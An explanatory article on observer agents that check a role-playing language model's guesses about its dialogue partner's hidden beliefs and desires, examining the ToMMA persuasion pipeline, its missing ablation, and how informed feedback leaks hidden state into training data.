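# Observer agents that correct a role-playing language model's misreading of its conversation partner

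## Hidden states and misread partners in simulated dialogue

In a simulated dialogue, two language models converse in text, each playing a character. The designer usually gives each model information hidden from the other, such as what its character wants or how much it would pay. A model playing a seller or a counsellor therefore has to infer the other character's hidden information from the conversation, and it often gets this wrong. Some researchers add a third model, an observer agent, that checks the guess and tells the seller or counsellor model how to revise it.

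The *role-playing agent* is the model that has to guess its partner's hidden state. The *partner* is the other party in the dialogue, usually a second model but sometimes a person. The partner's *hidden state* consists of the beliefs, desires, priorities or emotions that the designers gave the partner and kept from the role-playing agent. The *inferred state* is the role-playing agent's written guess. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others *theory of mind*.

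*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set-up, in which two agents negotiate five open issues in an employment offer or a supplier contract. Each agent gets a public list of the issues, a private table that divides 100 points among them, and a minimum score below which it should refuse a deal. On each turn, it produces a message, a complete proposed package and a decision to accept or not. The tables show exactly what each agent cares about most, but neither agent sees the other's table, so it can only infer its partner's priorities.

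Li, Chen and colleagues asked for the guess after the talks ended. In *MIND* (2026), a system for negotiating travel plans, the guess affects how the agents negotiate. An agent is prompted to rate the proposer's hidden priority from 1 to 10 by the strength of the wording, and then to choose whether to accept, yield, compromise or push. The prompt recommends yielding if the agent rates the other side's urgency above its own, so a wrong rating leads directly to a wrong move.

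### What the simulations are for

Researchers use simulated dialogue to produce training data. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) paired 50 assistant roles with 50 user roles and gave each pair ten tasks, producing 25,000 conversations without human writers. Researchers also use simulated partners to test agents. *SOTOPIA* (2023) places characters with private social goals in everyday scenes and scores their interactions. In *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), seller agents price vehicle extras across 7,500 episodes for simulated buyers whose valuation and patience are hidden.

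The third use is practice for people. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025), 94 novice counsellors talked to simulated patients. In *PieArena* (2026), students on a negotiation course bargained as sellers against an agent buyer during their final lecture. This kind of practice depends on a partner who holds something back, and simulated partners are often bad at that. Researchers who rehearsed interviews in *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) found the simulated interviewees unusually articulate and cooperative. Several complained that the interviewees revealed so much at the start that there was little left to probe for. Six participants in *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) did not want to rehearse with an AI at all, whatever the benefits.

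### Belief and desire

Much of the work on hidden states divides them into beliefs and desires. Wu, Schulz and Saxe (2024), in *How to Change a Mind*, give the example of Anne, who will go to the post office only if she believes it is open and wants to send a parcel. Getting her to go requires both conditions, but someone who wants to keep her at home can change either one, by telling her that the post office is closed or by mailing the parcel for her.

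Wu and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. They showed 80 adults short animations about animals and snacks, and asked whether making an animal move to a new place or leave its present one would take two changes or one. Adults chose two changes 89% of the time when the aim was to start an action, and 53% when it was to stop one. Children aged eight to ten showed the same difference, but children aged five to seven did not.

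Because of this asymmetry, the same mistake can matter a little or a lot, depending on the role-playing agent's goal. An agent that reads Anne's desire correctly but misreads her belief can still talk her out of the trip, because changing her desire is enough. It will probably fail to talk her into going.

### Why one model should not write both parts

The simplest way to produce a dialogue is to have a single model write both characters. The model then has access to both characters' private notes, so a character's lines can reflect information that the character couldn't know. *Persuasion Should Be Double-Blind* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about travel, in which one character prefers popular attractions and the other has private instructions to argue for avoiding tourist areas. The first character soon mentions "crowds" unprompted, which weakens its own case by anticipating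 an argument it couldn't have known was coming.

In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) ran 40 characters and 90 scenarios from SOTOPIA in two ways, with one model scripting the whole conversation or with two separate agents that each saw only its own side. In one task, two strangers at a party have to find out whether they share a friend. The friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the scripted conversations on average, compared with 39% for separate agents. In a haggling task, 94% of the scripted conversations ended in a sale, compared with 30% of those between separate agents.

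The leak also spoils the training data. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on scripted conversations and then let it play only one side, it closed 93% of its sales but barely improved at finding the mutual friend. It had learned to agree and to name a friend early, but it no longer had the other person's list, which had made early naming work in the scripts.

The remedy is *role separation*, in which each speaker gets its own model call and prompt, so neither sees the other's private information. Zhang and colleagues call this the double-blind condition. To test it, they had GPT-3.5 judge conversations, which passed if the character being persuaded showed no knowledge of the persuader's private strategy. Conversations from DailyPersuasion, a dataset in which GPT-4 wrote both sides, passed 78.57% of the time. Role-separated conversations built on scenarios from that dataset passed 95.56%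 of the time, and conversations between real people passed 97.77%. The people could not read each other's instructions, so their few failures are presumably the judge's errors, and role separation comes close to the best score this test allows.

Zhou and colleagues found that separate agents reached their goals less often than characters in a conversation scripted by a single model. A third condition, in which the agents spoke separately but could read each other's private information, helps explain why. On the mutual-friend task, these agents scored about as well as the single scriptwriter, so missing information, not turn-taking, had held the separate agents back. In haggling, seeing the other side's private information did not close the gap, because the scriptwriter steers both characters towards a deal, which has little to do with knowing what either of them wants. The models in these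 tests, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, are old, and the size of the gaps may not carry over to newer ones. The problem persists, though, as the 2026 agents of Li, Chen and colleagues correctly named their partner's top priority only about half the time.

Zhou and colleagues proposed, among other fixes, having agents periodically write down what they infer about their partner. The inference may still be wrong, but another model can then read it.

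### Four ways to misread a partner

An agent can misread its partner by merging two separate concerns. Imagine an agent selling an evening course to a partner who answers, "I want my weekends back, and fine, the fee is lower than I thought." The partner desires free weekends. They also believed the fee was higher, but have just dropped that belief. If the agent records "wants a cheap course that leaves weekends free", its next line will address the price, which is no longer an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues describe a real case in which a holiday budget was mixed up with a wish to relax.

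**Projecting one's own preferences.** A job candidate says, "The salary looks fine, but could we talk about where I'd be working?" The recruiter, whose private point table gives most of its points to salary, records salary as the candidate's top priority. To isolate this error, Li, Chen and colleagues gave finished transcripts to a model that had taken no part in the talks and varied only its private point table. The model correctly named the partner's top priority more often when its table matched the partner's than when its table ran the opposite way, a difference of 15 percentage points. A projected guess can therefore be right when the two sides happen to want the same things. In a related and well-documented error, human negotiators assume a conflict on issues where both sides want the same outcome. The agents in this study also missed most of those shared interests.

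**Keeping an outdated guess.** In the post office example, suppose the partner says, "Oh, it's open on Saturdays? Then I can go after lunch." An agent whose notes still read "believes it is closed at weekends" will keep arguing about opening hours. The nearest experiment used a cooperative search game, not role-play. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) had three agents search rooms for bombs and defuse them. Agents learned what a teammate had done only if the teammate reported it, so their picture of what the others knew could easily become outdated. Asking the agents to keep a written record of their beliefs and update it every round cut the average time for a GPT-4 team from 28.3 rounds to 12.3. The gain is large, but it rests on three trials per condition, and the record mostly covered rooms and bombs rather than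 teammates' beliefs.

An agent can infer a stronger preference than its partner expressed. For example, someone planning a trip might say, "I must say, Thursday would be nice." The prompt in *MIND* gives "must" as an example of wording that signals a priority of 9 or 10, and "nice to have" as an example of 1 to 4. An agent that relies on the first cue will record a near-absolute demand for Thursday. This error is easy to overlook because the partner does prefer Thursday, though not strongly.

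### Checking a state and grading a performance

An observer that corrects these errors checks whether the inferred state, or the reply based on it, fits the partner. Many models that comment on a dialogue instead judge whether a speaker was polite or persuasive, or got a good price. Papers often use the word "critic" for both kinds of model.

SOTOPIA's scoring is a clear case of grading. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) lists its seven scores, which cover goal completion, the relationship, material benefits, social rules, believability, keeping secrets and gaining knowledge. The knowledge score comes closest to measuring how well an agent understands its partner, since it rewards the agent for finding things out, but it does not compare a stated guess with the partner's actual state. The feedback in the counselling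 study of Louie and colleagues is a less clear case. Their feedback model grades skills such as empathy and asking questions, and their design distinguishes a reflection that captures the client's core concern from one that misses the emotional nuance, which requires some view of what the client feels. But the model grades the counsellor's sentence, and the counsellor never has to state a guess about the client's feelings.

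The difference matters because an agent can guess correctly about its partner and still perform badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave bargaining agents their counterpart's preferences. The agents represented those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. Conversely, Lei points out that a seller can close many deals while pricing badly, because it has not worked out what its buyers would pay. A critic that counted sales would miss the bad pricing.

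The critics that researchers added to role-play in 2023 evaluated how well the agents performed. In *CAMEL*, one agent might play a stock trader who gives instructions and another a Python programmer who carries them out. An optional critic, which can be a model or a person, selects among their proposals or gives them feedback. According to *Critic Agents and Tree Search*, CAMEL-AI's guide to the software, the two agents generate several possible replies, the critic picks one and explains the choice, and the explanation is used in later turns. The guide reports some gains but notes that self-consistency, a simpler method that samples several answers and keeps the most common one, remains competitive on many tasks. The trader and the programmer work from the same task description and share the goal of finishing the task, so the critic has no hidden desire to interpret.

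In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) added a critic to a bargaining game between two language models. The seller asks $20 for a balloon and the buyer offers $10. After they finish, the critic, a third model, reads the dialogue and gives one player three suggestions for getting a better price, such as stressing how rare the balloon is or being ready to walk away. That player then bargains again with the advice in its prompt, against an opponent with no memory of the earlier round. When Claude-v1.3 played the seller, the average price rose from $15.40 to $16.98. Over several rounds, most sellers kept pushing the price up, but more of their deals fell through.

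For comparison, Fu and colleagues also wrote ten suggestions in advance and gave the seller three of them at random, regardless of what had happened in the dialogue. The same seller's average was then $16.89. Random advice did almost as well as advice from a model that had read the conversation, so general bargaining tips would account for nearly all of the gain, and little of it can have come from a better reading of that particular buyer. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) discusses this critic alongside a "remediator" agent that repairs breaches of social norms in negotiations. Like the critic, the remediator addresses how a speaker behaves rather than what the speaker has understood.

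Later bargaining feedback dealt more directly with the partner's hidden state. The guidance in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) leads a buyer to estimate the seller's cost, which it puts at "closer to $400" in one example, instead of planning to feign disinterest. Unlike a tactic, such an estimate can be factually wrong, and a second model that knew the seller's real cost could correct it. Zhang and colleagues built their observer on this principle. It compares the persuader's written guess with the partner's actual belief and desire.

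## An observer that is shown the true state: the ToMMA persuasion pipeline

*Persuasion Should Be Double-Blind*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a pipeline called ToMMA to produce dialogues in which a persuader, the role-playing agent, tries to talk a partner into doing something. ToMMA's observer is an *informed observer* because it sees the partner's hidden state when it checks the persuader's guess about that state.

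The first version of the paper dates from February 2025, and a later revision describes the observer's job in formulas. The prompts are in the appendix, so readers can follow a dialogue from its scenario to its last line.

### Writing the partner's hidden state

ToMMA takes its scenarios from DailyPersuasion. Each has a short background, two named characters and a goal. In one, a horticulturist named Alice wants her neighbour Bob, a longtime traditional farmer, to try vertical farming.

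A language model then writes Bob's hidden state in two steps. It first names a "preventive" action, which is what Bob wants to do now (keep farming as before), and a "generative" action, which is what Alice wants him to do. It then takes Bob's point of view and writes one belief and one desire for each action. For the preventive action, Bob believes the old methods have proved reliable, and he wants to keep his routine. For the generative action, he believes vertical farming is risky and could lose him money, but he wants a more efficient farm with a better yield.

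This layout comes from *causal theory of mind*, the view that people treat beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour and can therefore plan to change someone's behaviour by changing those beliefs and desires. Wu and colleagues note that earlier studies had mostly asked people to predict an action from a person's beliefs and desires, or to infer the beliefs and desires from the action. ToMMA bases its persuasion strategy on the asymmetry they found between starting an action and stopping one. To loosen Bob's attachment to the old methods, Alice has to undermine either the belief or the desire behind it. To get him to try the new method, she has to address both, by calming his worry about losses and showing him that the yield will improve.

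The recipe only works if each partner has one objection to overcome and one desire to satisfy, so the prompt restricts partners' beliefs and desires. Each belief or desire may rest on only one reason. The belief about the new action must be an objection to it, and the desire must be something the new action could satisfy. The prompt's examples do not fully follow these rules. In one, Sara wants John to go to the post office on Sunday, but John's listed desire is to rest on Sunday, which is a reason to stay at home.

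### A conversation with a fixed plot

The script has four rounds, or three when the partner has no competing plan. In each round the persuader speaks once and the partner answers once.

| Round | Persuader | Partner | Persuader's next guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives its view and asks why the partner prefers the present plan | States the belief and desire behind the present plan | That belief and desire |
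| 2 | Undermines one of them, by refuting it or by showing that the new action does the same job | Raises its objection to the new action | The belief behind the objection |
| 3 | Answers the objection | Asks whether the new action will really give it what it wants | The desire |
| 4 | Explains how it will | Agrees and ends the conversation | None |

Bob's conversation follows this plan closely. The prompt instructs the partner to include both the belief and the desire in its answer, so in the first round Bob repeats his hidden state almost word for word. He says that the traditional methods have been reliable for years and that he wants to maintain his proven routine. In the third round he asks, "can vertical farming really improve my farming efficiency and yield?", which restates his assigned desire to improve both.

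The persuader in ToMMA has an easier job than a negotiator who has to guess a hidden point table, because its partner is instructed to say what it thinks, one item at a time. A persuader that can find the right clause in the partner's last message will usually be right. The mistakes left for an observer to catch are likely to be narrow, such as writing down too much or labeling a belief as a desire. An observer that handles those well might still help little with a partner who conceals something.

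The script also sets in advance how the partner responds. By the third round, the partner is told in its prompt that it has given up its old plan and that the persuader has settled its doubts about the new one, regardless of what the persuader actually said. In the last round, the partner only has to show that it is willing to try the new action and close the conversation. If Alice had spent three rounds arguing about the wrong worry, Bob would still have been instructed to agree.

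A wrong guess by the persuader therefore does not change the outcome in ToMMA. It can make the dialogue less coherent, because the persuader's reply will not fit what the partner has just said. But counting successful persuasions in these dialogues cannot show whether the observer helped. DailyPersuasion has the same limitation. *PersuasiveToM* (2025), a set of test questions about dialogues from DailyPersuasion, describes partners who start out wanting something different and end by agreeing with the proposal or considering it.

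### The observer's three steps

The persuader writes each guess in a fixed format, with separate fields for the action, the belief and the desire. The observer receives the guess together with the conversation so far and the scenario, including the partner's true mental state. Its prompt then sets out three steps:

1. Check whether the guessed belief and desire align with the true ones.
2. Check for unnecessary details, since a belief or desire should contain only one point.
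3. If either check turns something up, give the persuader specific suggestions for refining the guess.

When the guess is already accurate, the observer is supposed to reply that no changes are necessary. The persuader revises its guess using the feedback and writes its next line based on the revised guess.

Suppose that after the second round Alice writes that Bob believes vertical farming is risky and that he distrusts new technology. The first claim fits Bob's hidden belief. The second is a reasonable guess given his habits, but it is not in his hidden state. The observer would tell Alice to address only the risk of losses, and her next line would then offer a way to limit them. In the published dialogue, she suggests starting with a small plot alongside the traditional one.

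The later revision expresses this loop in formulas. In simplified notation, let *s* be the partner's true state, *g* the persuader's guess and *H* the conversation so far. There are four operations:

- **Match:** *m* = 1 if *g* = *s*, and *m* = 0 otherwise.
- **Feedback:** *f* = Observer(*g*, *s*, *H*).
- **Update:** *g′* = Persuader(*g*, *f*, *H*).
- **Regeneration:** *u* = Persuader(*g′*, *H*), where *u* is the new reply.

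The formulas and the prompt define a match differently. The formula requires the guess to equal the true state exactly, but two sentences written independently are almost never identical. If Alice guesses that Bob is afraid of losing money on vertical farming, she has understood him, yet her wording differs from that of his assigned belief, so *m* would be 0. Taken literally, the formula would have the observer object to nearly everything. The prompt in the first version asks a language model whether guess and state "align", and lets the model decide how close they must be. The equality is probably best read as shorthand for that judgement, but it doesn't specify how strict the observer should be. A strict observer will interrupt often and mostly over wording, while a lenient one will let some real misreadings through.

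Even for a human reader, it can be hard to judge whether a guess is close enough to the true state. *MA²P* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later persuasion system from the same group, prints one partner's assigned state next to a model's guesses at it. Emily is unhappy with her boyfriend, and her friend Olivia wants her to leave him. Emily stays because she believes she may not find someone else. The model first guesses that she expects to end up alone and unhappy. A turn later, it guesses that she believes she *won't* find someone else. The first guess is close to Emily's fear but misses the reason for it, while the second gives the reason but turns a possibility into a certainty. An observer could reasonably accept either guess or send both back.

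Emily's other belief is a clearer case. Her assigned objection to leaving is that it is difficult to find a man who will treat her well. The model first guessed that she believes there are better partners who will treat her well, and then that she believes breaking free can lead to growth and to someone who values her. Both guesses are nearly the opposite of her assigned belief. Between them, Emily had even asked, "what if I don't find someone better?" The second guess resembles Olivia's remark about breaking free and rediscovering oneself, so the model may have attributed her friend's argument to Emily.

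The error went uncorrected because MA²P has no observer with access to the assigned state, which would have made the error obvious. MA²P's instructions may also have contributed to it. ToMMA defines the belief about the new action as an objection, but MA²P's prompt specifies only the beliefs and desires that go with what the partner *should* do, and a model could easily interpret that as a request for reasons in favour.

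### The Bali example

Both versions of the ToMMA paper support the observer with one case study, about a holiday in Bali. The partner is assigned the desire to relax, but when it voices this desire, it also says "within my budget". The persuader includes both relaxation and a spending limit in its guess about the desire. The observer compares the guess with the assigned state, finds that the budget does not belong and tells the persuader to remove it. The persuader then writes a new reply based on a guess that mentions only relaxation.

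This repair is successful when measured against the assigned state, and it is the kind that ToMMA's theory requires. A worry about cost would count as a belief that stands in the way of the trip, and the script deals with beliefs one round before desires. A persuader that confuses a belief with a desire could go back to arguing about prices when the partner is waiting to hear whether the holiday will be restful.

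Judging by the transcript, the persuader may have read its partner's words correctly, and the observer may then have corrected it towards a state that the partner had failed to act out. The partner did mention its budget, and the persuader seems to have followed its prompt, which told it to focus on the partner's last sentence. Most people who heard someone ask for a relaxing holiday within their budget would conclude that the person wanted to relax and had a spending limit. The partner went wrong by attaching a precondition to the desire, because its prompt for that round forbids it to do so or to bring in anything from earlier in the conversation.

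The persuader entered two concerns in the desire field, although its prompt allows only one. An observer could have noticed this error from the guess alone. It would have needed the hidden state only to decide which concern to remove, and the transcript and the hidden state support different choices.

Partners probably drift like this fairly often, because the prompts contain an example of it. In the example, Tom wants to watch a film and David would rather go for a walk. David's assigned belief is that a suitable film is hard to choose, and his assigned desire is to relax. In the second round, the partner is supposed to mention the belief but not the desire. In the sample answer, however, David says he doesn't want to spend too long choosing and that a poor film would be less relaxing. This reveals the desire and adds a complaint about time that isn't in his hidden state. The persuader's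 sample guess lists only the difficulty of choosing. A persuader that also listed the time or the relaxation would have reflected David's answer more fully, but it would have failed the observer's second check.

How much this matters depends on what the dialogues are for. ToMMA makes training data, and each dialogue is labelled with the partner's assigned state. Steering the persuader towards the label keeps the persuader's lines consistent with it. But the partner's remark that doesn't fit the label stays in the transcript, so a model will be trained on dialogues in which a customer mentions a budget and the salesperson ignores it.

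Rehearsal with real people is a harder case because they have more than one belief and one desire. In a small demonstration for MA²P, a first-year undergraduate held ten conversations with persuasion systems without knowing which system was which. When one system suggested a public speaking course, the student said that classes would be a bother and that their salary hadn't arrived yet. MA²P's reply addressed both points, offering recorded lessons for the first and payment by instalments for the second. ToMMA's observer looks for a single point in each field. If the persuader had put both of the student's obstacles in the same field, then under its instructions the observer would have had to treat one as unnecessary.

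ToMMA's prompt tells the observer to check only the persuader, but a model that sees the assigned state could check the partner too. It could compare each of the partner's lines with that state before the persuader reads it, and request a new line if the partner has added a budget that isn't in the state. The transcript would then match the assigned state more often, so a mismatch between the persuader's guess and that state would be better evidence that the persuader had misread something.

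Another way is to take the true state from the conversation itself. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) does this in ToM-BPD, a dataset that extends PersuasiveToM with labels for the partner's beliefs and desires. Annotators who have passed a qualification test work from the dialogue, and their labels then go through several rounds of automated and human checks. Someone labelling the Bali dialogue this way would presumably include the budget. But such labels can contain only what the partner showed, so they can't be used to test whether an agent has worked out what a partner was hiding.

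### What the comparisons with other datasets measure

ToMMA produces CToMPersu, a dataset of 6,275 dialogues in 35 domains, with 525 of the dialogues in the test set. A dialogue can belong to more than one domain. The domains vary widely in size, with 1,260 dialogues under education and only 25 under negotiation, 19 of them in the test set.

The paper compares CToMPersu with two older datasets, DailyPersuasion and PersuasionForGood, using GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. PersuasionForGood, in which people try to persuade others to give money to charity, is much smaller; *Large Language Models as Theory of Mind Aware Generative Agents* (2025) lists 1,017 conversations and 1,285 participants for its set of donation dialogues. GPT-3.5 rated the CToMPersu dialogues as more coherent and more persuasive than those in the older datasets. The same evaluation included the test for leaked private information,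 in which ToMMA's dialogues came close to those between real people.

These results are for whole dialogues, and ToMMA differs from DailyPersuasion in several ways: it gives each character its own model call, assigns the partner explicit beliefs and desires, fixes what happens in each round, has the persuader write down a guess, and adds the observer. Any of these could make a dialogue more coherent. The fixed plot seems a likely cause, since it makes the partner raise one concern at a time and the persuader answer it next. The result on leaked information is easier to attribute, because role separation was designed to produce it. The observer can hardly have contributed to that result, and its feedback could even pass hidden information to the persuader.

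The comparison with PersuasionForGood has further problems. Its conversations were all about donations and took place between people, who wander off the subject and can refuse to donate. ToMMA's partner is always persuaded within a few short turns. An evaluator that reads both sets may rate ToMMA's conversations higher because they are tidier, regardless of whether the speakers understood each other.

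A language model's opinion of what is persuasive also doesn't always match a person's. In their work on MA²P, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a newer model than GPT-3.5, choose the better of two dialogues or declare a tie, and compared its choices with those of human raters. They describe the agreement as moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.549, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the two dialogues were close, people declared a tie more often than the model did.

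The ToMMA paper also scores dialogues on causal theory of mind, meaning how far the persuasion works by changing the beliefs and desires that drive the partner's behaviour. This measure sounds the most relevant to an observer, and it also gives ToMMA its largest built-in advantage. Under ToMMA's prompts, the persuader must eliminate a belief or a desire in the second round, remove the objection in the third and satisfy the remaining desire in the fourth, and the partner must mention each of these at the right moment. Volunteers who asked a stranger for a donation had no such instructions.

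A good score on this measure therefore shows that the agents followed the script, which is useful to know because language models do not always do so. The partner in the Bali dialogue, for example, did not. But the score cannot show that the theory behind the script is a good account of persuasion, or that the persuader inferred anything correctly. If another team built its pipeline around appeals to authority and then scored every dataset on those appeals, its own dialogues would probably score highest too. Without its observer, ToMMA could still do well on causal theory of mind, since the instructions that produce the pattern are in the persuader's and partner's prompts.

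The paper also tested CToMPersu as a knowledge base for other language models, which became more persuasive in both automatic and human evaluations. This is better evidence that the dialogues are useful, because it measures their effect on other models. But the knowledge base again reflects every part of the pipeline, and a model could benefit from good arguments about vertical farming even if the observer contributed nothing to them.

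### The missing ablation

The ToMMA paper has no ablation of the observer. An ablation, the usual way to measure what a component contributes, removes that component and leaves the rest unchanged. The paper's case study shows how the observer is meant to work, but one example cannot show how often the observer steps in, how often it is right to, or how accurate the persuader's guesses were before and after.

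In the paper's appendix, the sample dataset entry for Bob contains the scenario, the assigned beliefs and desires, and the eight finished lines of dialogue. It has no field for the persuader's guesses or the observer's feedback, so a reader cannot tell whether Alice understood Bob straight away or needed correcting three times.

MA²P reports the kind of breakdown that ToMMA lacks, but its system has no informed observer. It uses the 525 test scenarios of CToMPersu and a partner that is free to refuse. The partner still has assigned beliefs and desires, and is told to accept once both are satisfied. A judge model decides after each turn, up to a limit of four, whether the persuasion has worked. Persuaders without added modules succeeded in 45% to 53% of the scenarios, depending on the model, so the script probably accounts for much of the universal agreement in ToMMA's own dialogues.

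The breakdown by module is for GPT-4o-mini, which succeeded 45% of the time on its own. When a separate module gave the persuader a written list of the partner's likely beliefs and desires, success rose to 57%. Adding a module that turns these guesses into concrete strategies raised it to 66%. The full system, which also picks a general approach based on what worked in earlier conversations, reached 79%.

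The increase from 45% to 57% is the most relevant to ToMMA. It amounts to about 63 more successful conversations out of 525, and it came from writing down a guess that nobody checked. ToMMA's persuader also writes down its guesses, so if its dialogues are better than those of a persuader that simply replies, some of the improvement could come from the writing alone. Without an ablation, we can't tell how much comes from the observer.

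Even this cleaner experiment does not establish that better guesses lead to better persuasion. MA²P's seven automatic measures cover success, reply quality, the spread between domains and the number of turns. None compares the guesses with the assigned states, although these were available for every scenario. Emily's conversation counts as a success even though the model twice got her view of leaving nearly backwards. It ended when she said that maybe she needed to think about what she truly wanted. Under the judge's instructions, clear interest or a wish to learn more counts as persuasion.

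Olivia's replies in that conversation were warm and fairly general, and they would have suited many people in Emily's position. Replies like these can be quite persuasive. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) finds that models can persuade without insight into the other person's state of mind. If so, a rise in persuasion rates would be weak evidence that an observer had improved anyone's understanding, and a flat rate would not prove that it had failed to.

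A direct test would not be difficult to run with ToMMA's existing material. The persuader makes two or three guesses in each of the 525 test scenarios, well over a thousand in all. One group of persuaders could keep their first guess, a second could reconsider it without help, and a third could revise it after feedback from the observer. The second group is necessary because a model sometimes changes its answer just from reconsidering it. Human readers would then judge the guesses before and after revision, once against the assigned state and once against what the partner said, to give a correction rate and a false-correction rate under each standard. The Bali guess would count as a correction against the assigned state, but quite possibly as a false correction against what the partner said.

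## What the observer knows and what its feedback gives away

ToMMA's observer can check a guess about the partner against the correct answer, which a language model wrote before the dialogue began. No such record exists when the partner is a real person, so the observer has only the conversation as evidence. With less information, an observer can correct fewer errors, but its feedback can also reveal less.

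### Three levels of access

In a hypothetical case, a recruiter agent offers its partner a job in another city. The partner answers, "It's a big move, I'd have to think about it." The recruiter writes down that the partner is worried about rent and offers a housing allowance. But the partner's assigned worry is leaving friends behind.

An observer that reads only the transcript can notice that nobody has mentioned rent, but it can't tell whether the recruiter has misread the partner or is trying out an allowance it can offer. If the observer also reads the recruiter's written inference, it can see that the recruiter has concluded without evidence that the partner is worried about rent, and it can tell the recruiter to ask what the worry is before responding to it. Only an informed observer can say that the worry is about friends.

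The transcript is available in every use of these pipelines. Access to the rest varies:

| Use | Hidden state | Written inference |
|---|---|---|
| Generating training data | Available | Available if the agent writes one |
| Testing an agent on a simulated partner | Available, but safe only for scoring | Available if the agent writes one |
| A person practising on a simulated partner | Available, but telling the learner defeats the exercise | Available only if the learner writes one |
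| An agent talking to a real person | Not available | Available if the agent writes one |

An informed observer can spoil a test by helping the agent with what the test measures. *LifeSide* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for digital companions, avoids this by keeping its informed judge out of the conversation. The judge reads the simulated user's hidden thoughts and then scores whether the companion responded to distress that the user had not voiced. Similarly, if a coach that had read a simulated patient's prompt told a trainee counsellor what the patient was holding back, the trainee would get no practice at finding it out.

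### How feedback passes on the hidden state

Zhang and colleagues write that ToMMA's persuader has no access to its partner's state, and that the state is used only to shape the partner's behaviour and to support evaluation and quality control. But quality control includes the observer's feedback to the persuader, and the observer's prompt does not forbid quoting the state, so the feedback could reveal it. ToMMA's test for leaked information would not catch this, because it checks for signs that the partner knows the persuader's strategy.

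The leak can be measured in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Suppose the recruiter's partner has one of four worries and one of two wishes, which makes eight equally likely states, and the recruiter guesses the wrong one. A message that leaves *n* states possible carries log₂(8/*n*) bits.

| Observer's message | States left | Information |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong." | 7 | 0.19 bits |
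| "The worry is wrong." | 6 | 0.42 bits |
| "The worry is wrong, but the wish is right." | 3 | 1.42 bits |
| "The worry is about leaving friends." | 2 | 2 bits |
| The full state | 1 | 3 bits |

Approval also leaks information. If the recruiter had guessed correctly, it would have learned from "no changes are necessary" that its guess was the true state, which is the full 3 bits. An observer that speaks only when something is wrong gives the same information by staying silent. Averaged over right and wrong guesses, a plain verdict carries about 0.54 bits. The leak adds up over repeated attempts, so limiting the rounds of feedback limits it. An agent that can guess again after each "wrong" will know the answer after at most seven of them.

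In a real dialogue, the states stop being equally likely as soon as the partner says something informative. If the agent gives its guess a probability *p*, the feedback "wrong" provides −log₂(1 − *p*) bits, which is one bit when *p* is 0.5. Naming the true state provides −log₂(*q*) bits, where *q* is the probability the agent already gave to that state. If the conversation has made the true state 90% likely, naming it adds only 0.15 bits.

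ToMMA's partners state their beliefs and desires almost outright, so its observer may often have little left to reveal. The observer's feedback gives away more when the partner conceals more, which is also when the agent most needs help.

By this measure, a transcript-only observer leaks nothing, because the agent can read the same text. The observer can still be useful, for instance by pointing out a remark that the agent overlooked.

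### What the leak does to training data

Letting the observer leak information can reasonably be defended, because ToMMA is meant to write dialogues, and a dialogue is more coherent when the persuader answers the right objection. The partner still learns nothing about the persuader's plan, so the partner doesn't undercut its own case as the traveller who mentioned "crowds" did.

*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives the hidden state to the assistant itself. An evolving record of a simulated user's beliefs, goals and mood shapes the user's messages, and an "Oracle" assistant receives the same record before it replies. A student model then trains on the Oracle's replies without access to the record. The argument is that an assistant that had to infer the user's state would sometimes get it wrong, and the student would then learn from replies containing those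 errors.

After training only on the dialogues, the student, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 24.5% to 66.0% on a test of whether a model's replies respect a user's preferences. But in that test the user has conveyed the preference earlier in the conversation, directly or indirectly, so the student can find it in the text. Wang and colleagues also did not train a second student on replies from an assistant without access to the record, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from that access.

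Their own mathematics shows what happens when the text does not settle the matter. Let *x* be the visible conversation, *s* the hidden state and *y* the reply. The student's best possible imitation of the Oracle is an average over all the states that fit the conversation:

*q̄*(*y* | *x*) = E[*q*(*y* | *x*, *s*)], with *s* drawn from the states compatible with *x*.

Suppose the recruiter's partner has said only that it's a big move, and all four worries are still equally likely. In data made with an informed observer, the recruiter then addresses the right worry each time. A student that imitates those dialogues perfectly will pick each worry a quarter of the time, so it will be wrong in three conversations out of four while sounding as sure as the recruiter it copied. It will also rarely ask what the worry is, because the coached recruiter seldom had to ask. Wang and colleagues warn that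 a model could express unwarranted confidence about people's mental states.

Self-distillation, which is used to train models on mathematics and other reasoning problems, has run into the same limit. In this method, a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen extra information, such as the solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a small model continued attempts that had gone wrong, it recovered 77% of the time with the correct solution in view and 37% without it. An empty reference gave 37% and an unrelated one 32%, so the benefit came from the content of the solution. On attempts that were already going well, seeing the solution made a difference of only 4 percentage points. An informed observer's feedback would probably also be concentrated in the dialogues where the agent was about to go wrong.

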